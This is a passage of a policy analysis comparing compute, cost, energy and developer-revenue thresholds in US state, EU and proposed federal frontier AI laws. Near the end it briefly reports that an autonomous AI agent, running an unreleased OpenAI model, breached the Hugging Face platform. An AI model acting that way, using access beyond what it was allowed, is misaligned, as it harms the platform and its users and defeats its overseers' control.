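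The first version of New York's bill set no minimum for distilled models, so if a student had distilled a frontier model for a few hundred dollars, the result would also have counted as a frontier model. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set a minimum compute cost of $5 million as the only threshold for distilled models. In the worked example, $5 million buys 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of the EU's threshold.

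The third test applied to the developer. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the duties fell only on "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A company that trained a frontier model from scratch would meet this test automatically, because that model alone had to cost more than $100 million. A company that only distilled might not. If it spent $6 million distilling a rival's model, it would have made a frontier model in the legal sense, but it would have had no duties as a large developer until it had made 17 such models. In practice, the distillation clause mainly stopped the largest companies from leaving their own smaller models out of their safety plans.

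New York has since dropped all three tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that her signature depended on an agreement with lawmakers to amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the $100 million cost test and the distillation clause from the definition of a frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the heavier duties now depend on yearly revenue above $500 million instead of spending on compute.

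Hochul's first reason was that the bill would place broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", as she put it in a December 2025 memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her second was that she wanted "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as quoted in the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* mentions a related concern, that companies operating nationally would face a patchwork of state rules.

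These are reasons for matching California, which had already chosen compute and revenue. They would have applied equally if California had chosen dollars and New York compute. New York's decision to drop the cost test is therefore little evidence about whether such a test works. New York never tried the test, because the amendments came before the Act took effect.

The original Act would not have covered a developer that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP for $69 million, using 8-bit numbers, but the amended Act will if training exceeds 10^26 FLOP by even one operation. A large company's $6 million distilled model would have counted as a frontier model under the original Act, but under the amended Act it will count only if it meets the compute threshold.

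### Dollar tests in other bills

Michigan's HB 4668 relies on dollars for the whole definition. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) has no figure in FLOP, and a developer must meet two conditions:

- It has developed a foundation model with compute that cost at least $5 million.
- Within the preceding 12 months, it has developed one or more foundation models with compute that cost at least $100 million in total.

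Both figures are based on prevailing US cloud prices at the time the developer used the compute. They are not adjusted for inflation, and no agency has the power to change them.

Because the larger figure is a total, a company that trains two $60 million models in a year would be covered, while SB 1047 would have exempted both models. A company that trained one $150 million model and then stopped training for more than a year would no longer be covered, even if millions of people still used the model. The bill had support from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025), but LegiList's *HB 4668* still listed it in a House committee in March 2026.

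A 2025 bill in the Massachusetts Legislature copied SB 1047's test almost word for word, including its thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million at average cloud prices.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) used the same two numbers but joined them with "or". It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a compute cost above $100 million, but didn't specify how to calculate that cost. Developers would have a reason to want to be covered, because a developer of a frontier model that published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol, would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. PPC Land reports that OpenAI backed the bill. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass, and Illinois later enacted SB 315, which has no cost test.

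### Both tests or either test

A legislature that uses two numbers has to decide how to combine them. Under a both-tests rule, like SB 1047's, a model is covered only if it passes the compute test and the cost test. Under an either-test rule, like SB 3444's, passing one is enough. The difference is easiest to see by converting the dollar figure into an implied compute threshold:

Both-tests threshold = the larger of 10^26 FLOP and ($100 million × FLOP per dollar)

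Either-test threshold = the smaller of 10^26 FLOP and ($100 million × FLOP per dollar)

The two tests coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations, because $100 million then buys 10^26. The table shows what happens above and below that rate.

| FLOP per dollar | Compute that $100 million buys | Both-tests rule covers models above | Either-test rule covers models above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 × 10^17 (worked example) | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
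| 10^18 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 10^19 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^26 |

Under the both-tests rule, cheaper chips have no effect at first. Once a dollar buys more than 10^18 FLOP, the compute test no longer affects which training runs are covered, and the threshold rises with every further improvement in hardware. Under the either-test rule, the threshold rises until it reaches 10^26 FLOP, after which the dollar test covers no additional runs.

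When a law imposes duties on the developers it covers, the both-tests rule favours those with modest budgets, especially those that train later on cheaper chips. The either-test rule favours a regulator that wants to miss as few powerful models as possible. It also covers expensive runs of less than 10^26 FLOP while compute is still costly, so it can burden a developer with old hardware. SB 3444 reverses these interests because it offers developers protection from liability. There, the either-test rule protects more developers, and a both-tests rule would have denied protection to a company that trained a large model cheaply.

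A legislature could also use different combinations of the tests for different duties, such as requiring incident reports from every developer above 10^26 FLOP but audits only from those that also spent $100 million. None of these bills did this with training cost, although California's final law does something similar with revenue.

### Does it matter that nobody decides to loosen the line?

The main objection to a cost test is that it exempts models once cheaper chips bring their training cost below the threshold, even though nobody has found those models to be any safer. Under SB 1047, this would have happened without a vote, a proposed regulation or any public notice beyond the annual inflation adjustment.

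Defenders of the cost test can reply that it was meant to limit burdens on developers and should be judged by whether it does. The text of SB 1047 supports them, since its findings call for avoiding the most severe risks while keeping AI innovation and access to compute open to academic researchers and start-ups. The compute test was meant to pick out risky models, and the cost test to spare developers for whom the duties would be too heavy. Indexing the dollar figures to consumer prices fits the aim of limiting burdens but makes little sense as a way to identify risky models. The committee's staff also described the loosening in writing before the Assembly passed the bill, so it was not an oversight.

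Supporters of a dollar threshold can also argue that some loosening is desirable. The staff thought that models trained with 10^26 FLOP might turn out to be harmless, and that in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously alongside models a thousand times larger. A cost threshold would exempt such models without anyone having to act.

As compute got cheaper, the cost test would release models from the bill whether or not they had turned out to be harmless. Because a model had to meet both the cost test and the compute test, one whose compute cost less than $100 million could not be covered without new legislation, even if there was evidence that it was dangerous. The staff's assurance that the legislature could step in depends on somebody asking it to. Companies newly covered by a fixed compute threshold have a strong reason to lobby for a higher one, but a company that escapes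 a cost threshold because its chips were cheap has no reason to mention it, and the public may not know that the model would once have been covered.

A legislature mainly concerned about burden can reduce it more directly by giving small developers lighter duties. A start-up with a dangerous model could at least tell the state about the model and report serious incidents, which costs far less than an annual audit. SB 1047 had no such lighter tier, so a developer owed the full set of duties, including the audit, for a model just above the cost threshold and none for a model just below it.

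## The case for an energy threshold

Prices cause much of the trouble with a dollar threshold. SB 1047, for example, had to specify a market price and a date for it. An energy threshold avoids this problem because a kilowatt-hour is the same amount everywhere, whether chips are scarce or plentiful, and needs no adjustment for inflation. Utilities already meter electricity, so a record of consumption often exists outside the developer's own books. A site that draws tens of megawatts also needs cooling equipment that is hard to hide.

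Even so, hardly anyone proposes energy as the unit. None of the frontier AI laws in the EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois sets a threshold in energy. Heim and Koessler ranked eleven possible metrics for regulating AI models, and energy was not among them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four contain thresholds, all in total operations, operations per second or numbers of chips. Five of the eight would monitor power consumption, but only to find hidden data centres.

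### Energy in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to an energy test, in the Annex XIII criteria for placing a model in the systemic-risk class. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, the item on training computation lets the Commission use a count of operations or infer the amount from "a combination of other variables", such as the estimated cost, length and energy use of the training.

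Energy here is a way to estimate compute when there is no direct count. The item gives no figure in kilowatt-hours, and the word "combination" suggests that an energy estimate alone would not be enough. The automatic presumption in Article 51, as the European Commission reproduces it, uses only FLOP.

The drafters had good reason to ask for a combination, because different chips perform very different numbers of operations with the same energy. Nvidia's B200 chip of 2024 performs about three times as many operations per unit of energy as the company's A100 of 2020, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A regulator who knows only how much energy a run used could therefore misjudge its compute by a factor of about three.

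### Why megawatts cover buildings

An energy threshold could apply to the energy used in a training run, in megawatt-hours, or to the power of a site, in megawatts. Power is the rate at which a site uses energy, so a 100-megawatt site at full load uses 1,000 megawatt-hours in ten hours.

American legislators have mostly set thresholds in megawatts. A bill in Congress would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Maine's legislature voted in April 2026 to suspend construction of data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, according to IT Brew's *Maine's data center moratorium suspends large projects* (2026).

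New York's legislature also chose 20 megawatts as the threshold for a one-year pause on new permits. According to National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval*, the bill counts any computing facility with a peak demand of one megawatt as a data centre and adds renewable-energy duties from five megawatts. *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026) reports that by July a moratorium was in effect while the wider legislation was on hold.

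These measures deal with electricity supply, water and pollution, and megawatts suit that purpose because a building strains the grid whatever its computers are doing. But megawatts are a poor way to identify frontier models. The run of 10^26 FLOP in the worked example uses about 97 gigawatt-hours. A site just under 20 megawatts could complete it in about 200 days without reaching the threshold in Maine or New York. A 60-megawatt site that only runs trained models to answer users' questions would have to report under the federal bill.

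A developer could also stay below the federal line by splitting a training run across sites. The run in the worked example draws 140 megawatts for 29 days, so three linked sites could share it at about 47 megawatts each. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* makes the same objection to any threshold that applies to one facility at a time. In response to the general worry about hidden training, Transformer argues that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars is unlikely to lie to the government about it. That is a fair answer to concerns about secrecy, but it doesn't address a developer that splits a run openly.

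The 2023 US executive order covered large computing clusters as well as models, and it set the threshold for clusters in operations per second. An energy threshold for models would have to be in megawatt-hours, added up over every site and every month of a training run.

### How far a 100-gigawatt-hour line would move

One hundred gigawatt-hours is 3.6 × 10^14 joules. At the worked example's 2.9 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, that is about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, almost the same as the threshold in the state laws. Chip data give a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers. If the chips run at 40% utilisation and the rest of the site draws as much power as they do, the rate falls to about 2.8 × 10^11.

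Estimates of the yearly improvement in energy efficiency range from 29% to 40%. Epoch AI's 2024 figure is 40% for leading chips. Its 2026 overview repeats that number but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which works out to 29% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 34% a year for whole machines, almost entirely because of more efficient chips. The table applies each rate to a fixed threshold of 100 gigawatt-hours.

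| Rate of improvement | Compute per joule after five years | Implied compute threshold after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 29% a year (Epoch AI's doubling time) | 3.6 times as much | 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 34% a year (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 4.3 times as much | 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 40% a year (Epoch AI's headline rate) | 5.4 times as much | 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The middle row is probably the best guide, since an energy law would apply to whole installations. Changing the number format could add to the figures in all three rows, because a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can run about twice as many operations within the same energy threshold. Epoch AI thinks developers had captured most of the easy gains of this kind by 2025.

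An energy threshold, like a dollar threshold, exempts larger and larger runs as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's overview finds that computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, although a separate Epoch AI estimate puts the recent gain per dollar higher, at about 49% a year. Using energy instead of dollars protects the law from swings in chip prices, but makes much less difference to the long-run trend.

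Efficiency gains would not exempt the largest developers from an energy threshold. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. If that continued for five more years, power would rise 32-fold, far more than efficiency. The exempted runs would belong to developers who use the newest chips but are some way behind the leaders.

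An energy threshold would put developers with old chips at a disadvantage. A university training on A100s would use about three times as much energy as a company doing the same number of operations on B200s, so it could reach the threshold with about a third of the compute. A legislature that wanted to spare small developers would be unlikely to want this.

### Measuring the energy of one run

Epoch AI's estimate of the energy used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, shows how many assumptions go into a single figure. Epoch AI started from 246 million hours of work by H100 chips, each of which draws at most 700 watts. It multiplied by 2.03 for other computing hardware, such as network switches, and by 1.2 for cooling and losses in power equipment. It then took three-quarters of the result, because average draw during training is usually about that share of the peak. The total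 was 310 gigawatt-hours.

The same factors, applied to the 69 million chip-hours of the worked example, give very different answers depending on what the law counts.

| What the law counts | Power per chip | Energy for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips alone, average draw | 0.53 kW | 36 GWh |
| All computing hardware, average draw | 1.07 kW | 74 GWh |
| Whole site with cooling, average draw | 1.28 kW | 89 GWh |
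| Whole site with cooling, maximum draw | 1.71 kW | 118 GWh |

Every row describes the same run, but only the last exceeds 100 gigawatt-hours. A statute could resolve this by specifying average draw for the whole site, since that is what a utility meter records. But the result would then depend on the cooling. In a breakdown of power use at large AI sites, Epoch AI uses a factor of 1.4 at peak load for cooling and other building overheads, and notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two. If the factor were 1.4 throughout the run, the third row would rise from 89 to 104 gigawatt-hours and exceed the threshold.

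A developer just above an energy threshold could get below it by improving its cooling, without making its model less capable, which is seldom possible under a compute threshold.

Chips also draw power while they wait for data or for engineers to repair a fault. If utilisation fell from 40% to 30% and the power draw stayed the same, the run in the worked example would need 130 gigawatt-hours instead of 97. Under an energy threshold, the less efficient developer would count as the more dangerous one unless the law excluded idle power. A site's main meter cannot separate idle power from power used for useful work.

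Most sites do more than train one model. Brookings cites estimates that as much as 80–90% of AI computing power goes to inference, or answering users. Much of the rest is experiments. Ostrovsky's overview includes estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, and in each case the final training run used less than a quarter of the developer's research and development compute. If both figures held at one site, at most about 5% of its computing would go to final training runs. Even with a perfect meter reading, a regulator would need the developer's job records to find that share.

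This problem grows when a training run covers several sites. Ostrovsky notes that frontier training could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, while the largest US power plant can generate about 7. A study listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* outlines how a 10-gigawatt run could be spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first. Anyone applying an energy threshold to such a run would have to collect a dozen readings and work out how much of the energy in each went to training.

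### What outsiders can check

The best argument for an energy threshold is that outsiders can see signs of energy use. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100 chips. At that size, operators tend to install rows of cooling towers, which look odd beside a fairly small building. At one megawatt, they use the same sort of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and a tenth of a megawatt of computing fits in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure is based on one open study, whose classifier found every larger site in its sample and missed every smaller one. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building.

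At the worked example's rates, a 10-megawatt site would need more than 13 months to perform 10^26 operations. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 40 megawatts, and satellites can easily find a site that size. But efficiency gains of 34% a year would cut the power needed to about 9 megawatts after five years, so a run at a fixed compute threshold could then fit in an inconspicuous building. A run at an energy threshold of 100 gigawatt-hours would still need about 42 megawatts to finish in 100 days, regardless of efficiency gains.

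The strongest technical argument for a fixed energy threshold is that the runs it covers stay easy to spot. But it drops runs as they become easier to hide, including runs that use as much compute as those it once covered. A regulator worried about catastrophe would have even more reason to want to know about those runs.

Finding a site also doesn't establish how much energy it uses. Utility records can reveal a large load that stays level day and night, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern, and the utility has to cooperate. Some developers also generate their own power. Epoch AI reports that mobile gas turbines appear to have been the main power source for xAI's Colossus data centre while it trained Grok 4. The local utility's meter would therefore have missed most of the energy used in one of the largest training runs of its time.

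### Energy as a cross-check

Energy is more useful for checking a declared compute figure than for defining which models a law covers. The EU AI Act already requires developers to document the data needed for such a check. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of the rules, technical documentation must include both the computational resources used in training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* cautions that many of the Act's energy requirements were still to be finalised.

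Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold, and 30 gigawatt-hours on H100 chips. At the worked example's rate, that much energy would be enough for about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as failed runs or experiments included in the energy total, but the regulator can ask the developer to account for it. The regulator would probably miss an understatement of only 15%, because changing the cooling factor from 1.2 to 1.4 alters the compute estimate by about as much.

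Energy does not need a threshold of its own when the regulator uses it to check a developer's declared operations. The regulator can base the check on the efficiency of the chips used in the run, so it stays accurate as hardware improves, and a developer with old chips faces no extra duties. But the figures for energy and operations must come from separate records. If the developer calculates its energy use from its declared operations, the two will agree even when the declaration is false. The regulator therefore needs meter readings, fuel records where the site generates its own power, and a log of which chips were used in the run.

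## The case for a dollar threshold on the developer

A legislature can set a threshold on a developer's yearly revenue or research spending, rather than on the operations, dollars or kilowatt-hours that go into a single training run. Dollars are better suited to measuring a company than a run, because falling chip prices change what a given run costs but don't directly affect whether a company with $500 million in revenue can afford a safety team and an auditor.

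### A law that starts with the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers rather than to particular models. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Research counts if it aims to train models on broad data to do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

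Much of the argument concerns risks that no single model creates. A company might guard a secret training method so carelessly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might own a highly capable model that lacks information about making biological weapons and a weaker one that has it, which could be dangerous when used together. It could also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each trained with little compute. Duties that apply only to individual large models would not address these risks.

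Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American law regulates banks largely as institutions. A drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next, so the law regulates each drug separately. They think frontier AI is closer to banking because a widely used model needs constant monitoring.

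Starting with the company also avoids some drafting problems. A law about models has to specify when a modified model becomes a new one and whether to count compute used for failed runs or for generating training data. Under a developer threshold, the company could report at regular intervals on whatever it is training or using.

These arguments concern a law's duties more than its threshold. As Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, a statute can use a compute threshold to select developers and then regulate everything those developers do, including how they guard their secrets. They call this a sensible intermediate step. A spending threshold makes a difference when a company does frontier research but has no model above the compute threshold. They give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, which could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost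 certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

### Experiments and final runs

A compute threshold counts the operations behind one model, but most of a developer's research compute goes to other work, much of it experiments. In the estimates Ostrovsky collected, the final run takes less than a quarter of the total. At that share, a developer that pays $139 million for the final run, as in the worked example, has spent more than $556 million on research compute.

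Experiments matter to a regulator because companies use them to learn how to get more capability from each operation. A company could spend $1 billion testing methods and then use the best of them to train a powerful model for $50 million. A $100 million threshold on the training run would exempt the model, but a threshold on yearly research spending would cover the company.

The estimates come from only three developers, though, and a start-up that puts nearly all its money into one run would have a very different split. Research spending also measures a programme's size rather than its danger, since a company could spend most of its $1 billion on making a chatbot cheaper to run.

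### What company accounts show

Companies already add up their revenue for tax authorities and investors, and outside auditors check the accounts of listed companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect legislators without technical training to follow changes in company spending more easily than changes in models. They also think a developer threshold would need revising less often.

Research spending is harder than revenue to identify in a company's accounts. A company that buys $900 million of chips normally records them as an asset and spreads the cost over several years, so its expenses for the first year include only a fraction of the price. It may use the same chips to train models one week and serve customers the next, so someone has to divide the cost between the two uses. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, the company would also have to decide which of its projects aim at human-level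 generality. The answers could determine whether the law covers a developer that spends close to $1 billion a year, but not one that spends $5 billion.

### How California arrived at $500 million

An earlier version of California's SB 53 set the revenue threshold for large developers at $100 million. By September 2025, legislators had raised it to $500 million, one of several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation.

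The higher figure matters most to mid-sized companies. A developer with $300 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 FLOP would have counted as large under the earlier version, but owes only the basic reporting duties under the enacted law. New York and Illinois then adopted California's number, so a concession in one legislature now determines who counts as large in three states. The concession fits a pattern that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds across state legislation, where the most demanding bills stalled while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

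The threshold applies to gross revenue, so an oil company that trained a frontier model would count its oil sales. This makes sense if the purpose is to find companies that can afford to comply. Revenue alone would cover thousands of businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI, and the compute threshold keeps them out. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that the state laws use revenue only to define large developers, so even a laboratory with no sales owes the basic duties.

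### Federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation that combines a compute threshold with a dollar threshold on the developer. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It had two revenue thresholds, $50 million for any duties and $500 million for the heavier ones, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors then split up the draft. In July they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which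 contains the draft's safety rules with new thresholds that include research spending.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. It pairs revenue with the cost of compute and contains no figure in FLOP.

| Proposal | Test for the model | Test for the developer | Changing the thresholds |
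|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | An agency reviews them at least yearly |
| Great American AI Act draft | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $50 million in revenue last year; heavier duties above $500 million | A federal official recommends changes yearly from 2028 |
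| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | None for basic duties; for large developers, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A Commerce Department official can raise them |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of compute at US cloud prices | At least $500 million in revenue from the system last year | The Secretary of Homeland Security updates the definitions yearly |

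Congress had passed neither bill by 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By then, Trahan had published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act, under which the Act would leave more protective state laws in force, but had not published new bill text.

In Anthropic's framework, the developer test largely determines which companies are covered. At the worked example's prices, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, so nearly any company that spends $1 billion a year developing general-purpose models will pass the compute test. The proposal would cover Anthropic and its largest rivals but not smaller competitors.

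The Great American AI Act draft would have exempted developers with less than $50 million in revenue from frontier duties, whatever they had trained. The FRONTIER Act removes that exemption. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, every developer above 10^26 FLOP would publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to follow a published safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A third tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending, over 36 months. Those companies would have to retain a licensed outside body to continuously assess whether their precautions are adequate.

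The 36-month window keeps a company in its tier for some time after a large project ends, whereas Michigan's bill would stop covering a developer after 12 months without training. It also lowers the threshold, since $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. The FRONTIER Act counts costs a company has paid or incurred, however it accounts for them, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by spreading the cost of its chips over later years.

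The official who reviews these thresholds at least every two years could raise them but not lower them. Yet the bill requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which can be a reason to lower a compute threshold. If dangerous models became much cheaper to train, only Congress could extend the law to them.

The Kill Switch Act's revenue test is narrower than the others because it counts only revenue that the system itself earned in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the test would exempt a company's newest model until at least the January after its release. A model the company uses only internally would stay exempt. Broadband Breakfast notes that the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent was using a model OpenAI had not released.

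### Three invented developers

Three invented companies show how much these rules differ. The first is a rich company that earns most of its AI revenue from an unusually efficient model. The second is a start-up that has put most of its money into one large run. The third is a laboratory that has wealthy investors but has barely begun to sell anything. Compute costs are calculated at the worked example's rate of 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

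| | Rich company | Start-up | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $8 billion, including $3 billion from AI | $30 million | $20 million |
| Revenue over 36 months | $20 billion | $40 million | $30 million |
| AI development spending last year | $2 billion | $280 million | $2 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | $5 billion | $350 million | $3.5 billion |
| Largest training run | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
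| Compute cost of that run | $56 million | $208 million | $417 million |

The next table applies each rule to them.

| Rule | Rich company | Start-up | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not covered | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Great American AI Act draft | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
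| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not covered, if only the final run counts | Not covered | Not covered |

The rich company is exempt from every rule that starts at 10^26 FLOP, although it spends $2 billion a year on AI. The Kill Switch Act might still apply to it, because the bill refers to compute used to develop a system, not only to train it. If the Secretary counted experiments, the total could easily pass $100 million.

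The FRONTIER Act would give the laboratory the same light duties as the start-up, even though the laboratory has spent ten times as much over three years. The laboratory's revenue is $20 million short of the $50 million minimum, so a $20 million contract would move it up a tier without any change in its research.

Most leading developers are easier to classify. A company with billions of dollars in revenue, a similarly large research budget and a widely sold model trained with more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP would fall under all six rules.

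### Newcomers without revenue

Investors can give a new laboratory billions of dollars before it has a product. A revenue threshold will then miss a company whose research programme is as large as an established rival's. A developer threshold can avoid this by counting spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording also includes planned spending, so it would apply during a laboratory's first expensive year. Anthropic's framework covers developers with either high revenue or high spending, so it includes the new laboratory too.

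The FRONTIER Act applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both a spending threshold and a revenue minimum, so a laboratory that spends heavily but earns little is exempt from them. The revenue minimum seems unnecessary, since a laboratory that has spent $1 billion on development can pay for a yearly audit.

Some critics worry instead that developer thresholds will catch start-ups. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told WIRED it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in yearly revenue. WIRED responded that a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars in capital, so a handful of start-ups arguably could meet it. But a start-up with that much money has little need for an exemption meant for companies that can't afford to comply.

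### Affiliates and inflation

A company might divide its research among several subsidiaries so that each stays below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already deals with such splits in other fields. Banking regulators look for common control, for example, and labour law has a test for treating linked businesses as one employer. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that an artificial split would be obvious.

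Both House bills add a developer's figures to those of its affiliates, but they define affiliates differently. The Kill Switch Act includes parents, subsidiaries and companies under common control. The FRONTIER Act refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that covers a subsidiary's subsidiary but not a subsidiary the developer controls directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a company near the threshold would have a strong incentive to rely on it. Counting affiliates can also bring in small companies, because a new laboratory controlled by a large company may qualify as large from its first day.

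Inflation slowly lowers the real value of a fixed developer threshold, so the threshold reaches smaller companies over time. If prices rise 3% a year, $500 million in ten years will be worth about $372 million in today's money. Anthropic would adjust its revenue figure for inflation, and the FRONTIER Act lists inflation among the reasons for raising a threshold. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect on a research-spending test, because $1 billion pays for more experiments each year, but they affect only part of the budget, which also includes salaries.

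### Dangerous models from small companies

A dollar threshold on the developer would miss a small company with a dangerous model, even if the threshold were adjusted for inflation and affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons. They would still want special rules for the largest developers, because they expect some of the newest risks to arise there. For smaller developers, they admit they have no "very good answer". A second developer threshold might work if only a few smaller companies had such models. If many did, Ball and Ramakrishnan would put money into protecting critical infrastructure, and they doubt that restrictions on owning or using the models would work without close international cooperation.

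The basic duties in the state laws address part of this problem, but Anthropic's framework has no lower tier with such duties. The start-up in the example would have no obligations under it, even though the start-up's model used 15 times the framework's compute threshold for models.

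## How far falling hardware prices move a dollar threshold

Unlike a threshold on a company's revenue, a $100 million threshold on the cost of a training run loosens as chips get cheaper, because larger runs fall below it. This is close to certain over a decade, but much less so over two or three years. The price of buying computing power fell steeply up to the end of 2025, but rental prices, which SB 1047 and several similar bills would have used to measure cost, rose for much of 2026.

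### Buying, owning and renting a chip

The same H100 chip can have three different costs. Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $26,000 for the chip alone in 2025. An owner can calculate an hourly cost by adding a share of the server and network costs to that price and dividing the total by the hours the chip will work. A cloud customer pays an hourly rent, which also has to cover electricity, the building, idle time and profit.

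Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the price of an H100, with its share of the server and network, at $24,000 to $48,000. At the midpoint of $36,000, a chip that runs continuously costs about 68 cents an hour before electricity if the price is spread over six years, a period some cloud companies use in their accounts. Over three years, it costs $1.37 an hour. The 69 million chip-hours in the worked example would therefore cost an owner about $48 million or $95 million, both below $100 million, while renting at $2 an hour would cost $139 million.

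SB 1047 and Michigan's HB 4668 valued every developer's compute at cloud prices, so thresholds like theirs move with the price of renting hardware. Purchase prices still matter because competition between cloud companies should eventually bring rental prices towards the cost of owning the hardware, but the two can diverge for years.

### How much more a dollar buys each year

For the newest estimate of price-performance, Epoch AI divided the combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, covering 24 kinds of chip, by the money spent on them. By this measure, a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year in constant 2025 dollars, doubling every 1.7 years. Without adjusting for inflation, the annual increase was 45%.

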